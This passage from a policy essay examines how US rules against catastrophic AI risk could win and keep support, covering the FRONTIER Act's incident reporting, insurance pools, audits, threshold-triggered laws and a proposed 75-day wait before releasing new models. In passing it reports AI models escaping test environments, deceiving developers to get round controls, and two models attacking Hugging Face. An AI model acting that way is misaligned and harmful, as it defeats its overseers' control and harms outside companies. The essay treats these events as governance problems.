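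Party control in Congress also changes in January. Axios expected in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own AI plan instead of Trahan's bipartisan deal. In September, however, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited her work as an example of what his party was doing. Trump would still have to sign any bill that passes, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

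## How can rules against catastrophe gain and keep support?

Some members of Congress now sponsor bills on catastrophic AI risk, but no such catastrophe has happened yet, and few voters rank the risk as their top concern. Some proposals for building support would make the danger visible before it hurts anyone. Others would give an organised group a reason to defend the rules, or have a law ready for when the public is paying attention.

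### Counting escapes and close calls

Requiring developers to report incidents creates a record where none exists. If every developer has to tell the government when a model escapes its test environment, officials can compare companies and see whether escapes are becoming more common.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to report theft of or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, according to Lori Trahan's office (2026). Deception would count only if it happened outside a test designed for it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer would make that judgement first, and Americans for Responsible Innovation has objected that employees who disagreed would have no channel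 for a complaint.

Reporting requirements may be the easiest part to pass. Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, wants them in a separate bill because he thinks it would attract more support from both parties, according to PYMNTS.

Reports help only if someone acts on them. The July bill would send them to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who might not act. The FAA had years of reports about the helicopter route over the Potomac and left it open. Federal law gives the transport secretary 90 days to answer each recommendation from crash investigators. The FAA can still disagree, but the refusal is in writing, so legislators can quote it later. An AI law could also require written answers by a deadline.

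It could also send reports to more than one office. The June draft would have let state attorneys general receive non-public information and share in enforcement, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure", as Lori Trahan's office put it. Gormley called attorneys general proxy advocates. Most are elected, and they have the staff to pursue a technical case.

Whoever receives safety reports has to pick out the ones that matter. Suppose a broad rule brought in 2,000 reports a year, ten of which signaled serious danger. A screening program that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would give investigators nine real warnings and about 100 false ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, includes this sorting among the early choices California faces in carrying out its 2025 frontier AI law. The report values the law mainly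 as a source of evidence, because officials may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may act too late if they wait.

Published tests let people compare companies. American regulators have published crash-test results for cars since the late 1970s, which has given manufacturers a reason to improve because buyers can choose a safer rival. But a safer car protects its buyer, while a customer who chooses a safer AI model gets almost none of the benefit of the lower risk of catastrophe. Olson's theory therefore predicts that few customers will pay extra for a safer model. Legislators and insurers have more use for AI test results than customers do.

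Official exercises can show people what a disaster would do before it happens. In July 2004 federal and Louisiana officials worked through an imaginary hurricane, Pam, that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, before they had finished the resulting plans. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a simulated flu pandemic that killed 586,000 Americans. Its unpublished report described agencies unsure who was in charge, and COVID-19 arrived within months. Few voters had heard of either exercise, so officials faced no political consequences for leaving the work undone. An exercise simulating an AI disaster would do more if the findings were public and a named official had to report on progress a year later.

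### Who would lobby for safety?

In *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, Cameron recommends "judo politics", deliberately changing which sides are organised. Representative Henry Waxman did this for people with diseases so rare that drug companies saw no profit in treating them. He helped the patients organise, and Congress then subsidised the drugs.

Cameron gives an example of a policy that created its own defenders. The first President Bush's acid rain programme let power plants that burned dirty coal buy permits from cleaner plants. The public soon forgot about the programme, but the clean companies earned windfalls from it and fought attempts to weaken it. By 2012, court rulings and newer regulations had made the permits almost worthless, but emissions had already fallen steeply.

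Future victims of an AI catastrophe can't organise, so someone else would have to profit from preventing one. Liability would give injured people and their lawyers a financial reason to sue developers. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat has drafted a bill that would make such suits easier. But lawsuits deter the largest disasters poorly, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. They also lead companies to organise against liability, as Bayer did when it campaigned for protection from the Roundup cases.

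Insurers have a reason to prevent accidents because they pay for them, and they can inspect a customer before covering it. But they set prices from past losses, and there are none from AI catastrophes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes how unpredictable court awards in the 1980s left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day-care centres unable to afford insurance or, in some cases, to get it at all.

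The American nuclear industry found a way around this problem. Each reactor's owner must buy private insurance. If an accident at any reactor in the country costs more than that reactor's insurance covers, all the owners must help pay for the remaining damage, and each owner's share can exceed $100 million. Owners therefore have a stake in one another's safety, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they set up a body to inspect every plant. A similar pool would give each frontier developer a reason to object to a careless rival, but it might also give them all a reason to play down the danger. Congress won the nuclear industry's cooperation by capping its total liability.

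Requiring outside audits would create an industry with an interest in keeping the requirement. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, called the FRONTIER Act the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. But auditors profit from compulsory audits even if the audits are easy to pass, and a developer that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Officials could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers.

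A compensation fund for smaller accidents would create claimants before any catastrophe. A company attacked by an escaped model, as Hugging Face was, would have lawyers, provable losses and a reason to defend the reporting rules behind its claim. But such a fund could also lose support, as the vaccine scheme did among many parents after officials narrowed its list of injuries.

### Laws written before they are needed

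For causes with no organised supporters, such as asteroid defence, Cameron advises having a complete plan ready for the day an event makes it popular. He expects opponents to respond by asking for more study until the public loses interest.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had a draft ready before the attack on Hugging Face, but preparation was not enough. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, including one with reporting and audit duties for developers of advanced AI (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

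Some lawmakers responded to the same attack by quickly drafting legislation. The House "kill switch" bill appeared within days (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

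Subramanyam's approach has a good precedent, since the 1938 drug law got its best provision from a clause added to an existing draft. The shutdown power fits the event less well, because officials can't stop an attack they don't know about. Neither measure would do much about a model that stayed within its intended environment and helped a customer design a pathogen. Congress could reduce the risk of another 1,500-hour rule by passing a temporary measure at once and waiting for investigators to report before passing a permanent one, but this would also give opponents the delay they want.

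A legislature could pass a law now that takes effect only when a stated threshold is met, for instance when two independent testers find that a model can attack a power grid without human help. Supporters would not need to rally the public at that point, and companies would have less reason to fight a law that might never apply.

Rules that postpone companies' duties have a discouraging record, however. Congress waived Boeing's deadline for a new alerting system just as the deadline arrived, the EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI, and Colorado replaced its AI discrimination law before it took effect. In each case, companies fought hardest when they were about to bear the cost of complying. A rule triggered by a threshold would face the same pressure, unless crossing the threshold was so alarming that legislators dared not back down.

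A threshold also has to measure the right thing. Ball notes that many existing limits would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly among the most capable but owed much of their ability to extra training after the main run. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the audits and tests in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law rely on methods that don't yet exist. Someone would have to keep the threshold up to date, and companies would lobby them.

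### Keeping a rule in force

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A statute is harder to undo because repeal requires the support of congressional committees, both chambers and usually the president. Cameron thinks those obstacles are the main reason American policy changes so little.

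Franklin Roosevelt wanted to protect Social Security from repeal. He paid for it with a separate tax on wages so that workers would feel they had earned their pensions. With those taxes in place, he said, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". A rule against catastrophe gives no one a pension to defend, but audit firms or insured companies could have a similar stake in keeping it.

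An independent agency can keep working after the public has stopped watching, but it may be underfunded. Ball's example is the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which worked with outdated computers and too small a budget despite support from both parties. Appointed experts can also be removed, as 17 vaccine advisers were.

Reviews on a fixed schedule make officials look at the evidence in quiet years. They also create opportunities for lobbying, and a legislature can postpone them, as the current farm bill would do with pesticide reviews.

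Expiry dates win the votes of doubtful legislators and let Congress correct mistakes, but supporters then have to win every renewal. If a rule expires every three years and has an 80% chance of renewal each time, it has only about a 51% chance of lasting ten years. A 2015 law that helps companies share information about cyber threats lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and Congress revived it with short extensions. Roll Call reported that its long-term renewal was still held up in June 2026.

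Which provision expires matters as much as when it expires. An expiry date on a safety duty helps the duty's opponents, who need only block renewal. The June draft instead put the three-year limit on the override of state laws, so a delay in renewing the override would have helped the states.

### Quiet compromise or public pressure?

Campaigners disagree about whether to seek public attention. Leicht argues that once an AI issue becomes prominent, policy on it follows the public mood rather than the merits. He expects voters to blame AI if unemployment rises for any reason, and politicians to attach AI to causes they already had. He thinks frontier safety needs precise rules, because heavy-handed ones could lead companies to keep their best models for internal use, where the public has less influence over them. He would settle those rules quietly. For issues that will become prominent anyway,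 such as jobs, he would prepare sensible proposals for politicians to pick up.

Leicht cites Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who took up AI safety as part of their case against large corporations, as a cautionary example. He considers their proposal ineffective and says that even its supporters defend it only as a message. He admits that his own approach delays the public's say, but argues that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem first and let voters judge their record.

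The main objection comes from Culpepper's research, which finds that business does best when few people are watching. The ban on releasing dangerous models disappeared from New York's bill while the governor and legislators were negotiating the final text. Leicht replies that safety groups are well funded, unlike the campaigners who fought the tobacco industry, and that companies that refuse to compromise now will face worse rules from an angry public later. This concedes much of the objection, because it relies on the threat of public anger to make companies compromise, and somebody has to keep that threat believable.

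The June draft in Congress is a partial test. In *The Flood*, Leicht says that prominent safety groups rejected it because it overrode state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that ignored the draft's safety provisions, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht fears that this will drive other legislators away from the subject. Yet seven weeks later the sponsors returned with a narrower override, and Purser, who had criticised the draft, praised the new version. Pressure may have worked, but private talks were also under way, so the episode can't settle the dispute.

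A third group would lead with harms people already see. Social Change Lab, a British research group, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index of that willingness, environmental damage scored 100 and human extinction 14. Supporters of this approach also cite Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew partly out of the death of one teenager, Molly Russell, and covers far more than her case. But that law regulates online services, and there is little evidence that people moved to act by harm from a chatbot or a data centre go on to demand tests of dangerous capabilities. Broad alliances also limit which deals their members can accept. Leicht points out that unions and child-safety groups would never give up state laws in exchange for a narrow federal rule on frontier models.

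Public attention has been best at stopping measures, such as the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Leicht agrees. It has also forced votes on stalled bills, but it does little to settle details, as Dodd-Frank showed. The evidence favours drafting rules quietly and seeking attention once the text is ready, although nobody can choose when a scandal will happen.

### The case for private governance

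Rules against catastrophe have forgone benefits too, such as medicines that AI would have helped to discover sooner.

Ball, who now works at OpenAI, accepts that frontier AI needs oversight but doesn't want a single government regulator to provide it. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies all have reason to fear competition from AI, and he expects them to lobby such a regulator to hold AI back. He doesn't want to rely on the courts either, because judges and juries without expertise would write the first standards. He compares AI with electricity, whose suppliers aren't liable when a customer misuses it. He cites estimates that victims receive about half the money paid out in lawsuits, against 85% in the vaccine scheme.

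Under Ball's plan, a public commission would license several competing private bodies. A developer could choose to join one, which would set standards and audit the developer every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer over harm caused by customers who misused its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission found a private body careless, it could revoke that body's licence, and every company the body had certified would lose its protection. This would give careful companies a reason to avoid a lax certifier.

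Joining is voluntary, so the plan depends on the threat of lawsuits to attract developers. If certification costs $20 million a year, a developer that sees a 1% yearly chance of paying $3 billion over misuse expects to lose $30 million, and will join. A developer that puts the chance at 0.1% expects to lose $3 million and will stay out. The plan therefore works best where developers face the most danger from lawsuits, which is the situation Ball wants to avoid. Revocation might also be hard to use against a body that had certified all the largest companies.

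The protection wouldn't cover a model that escaped from its developer and did damage. Ball wrote in 2025 that OpenAI should be liable in such a case. More than a year later, two of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

### A 75-day wait

Suppose a developer that spends $20 billion a year on AI development faces a 75-day waiting period, the middle of the range Amodei proposed. During the wait, its researchers would build the next model with help from the older model instead of the new one. If the new model would have made them 20% faster, the company loses 15 days of progress, worth about $0.8 billion. If it would have doubled their speed, the company loses 75 days, worth about $4.1 billion. So companies would fight the wait hardest when the new model was most powerful, which is also when the wait would matter most.

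Customers and patients would have to wait longer for later models. If those models eventually saved 60,000 lives a year through better medicine, a delay of 15 to 75 days would cause roughly 2,500 to 12,000 deaths. The delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the probability of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people by more than one in 40,000 for the 15-day delay, or one in 8,000 for the 75-day delay. Nobody can measure risks that small, or identify the people who would die from either the delay or the catastrophe.

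A company that waited alone would lose between two weeks and two and a half months of its lead. If a law made every developer wait when its own model reached the same level, developers would keep their leads over each other, but their leads over foreign companies would shrink. Ball argues that *every month matters* in the contest with China, and opponents of a wait would make the same argument.

This rule would make almost everyone a little safer, and a few companies would pay for it, so it is a case of entrepreneurial politics. Two changes to the rule's design would alter that.

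| Design | Who pays | Who has a strong reason to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 75 days for every frontier developer | Developers, and later their customers | Almost nobody |
| The wait ends early if outside testers clear the model | The same people, but less | Testing firms, and developers that prepare well |
| Early ending, and defenders may use the model during the wait | The same people | Also hospitals, banks and the people who maintain widely used software |

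An early ending would let a company reduce an otherwise fixed loss by having good tests ready. It would also put the testers under pressure, since each day they took would cost the developer between $11 million and $55 million. FDA reviewers face similar pressure near deadlines.

Letting defenders use the model during the wait would go further towards interest-group politics. The wait would bar a company only from using the model to build its successor, so hospitals and banks could spend the 75 days using it to find and repair flaws in their own software. They already have lobbyists, and they would have something to lose if Congress abolished the wait. Officials could publish the number of flaws repaired, giving politicians a result to claim credit for. But every extra user would add to the risk of theft or misuse, and the repairs would do nothing about a model that escaped its developer's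 control.
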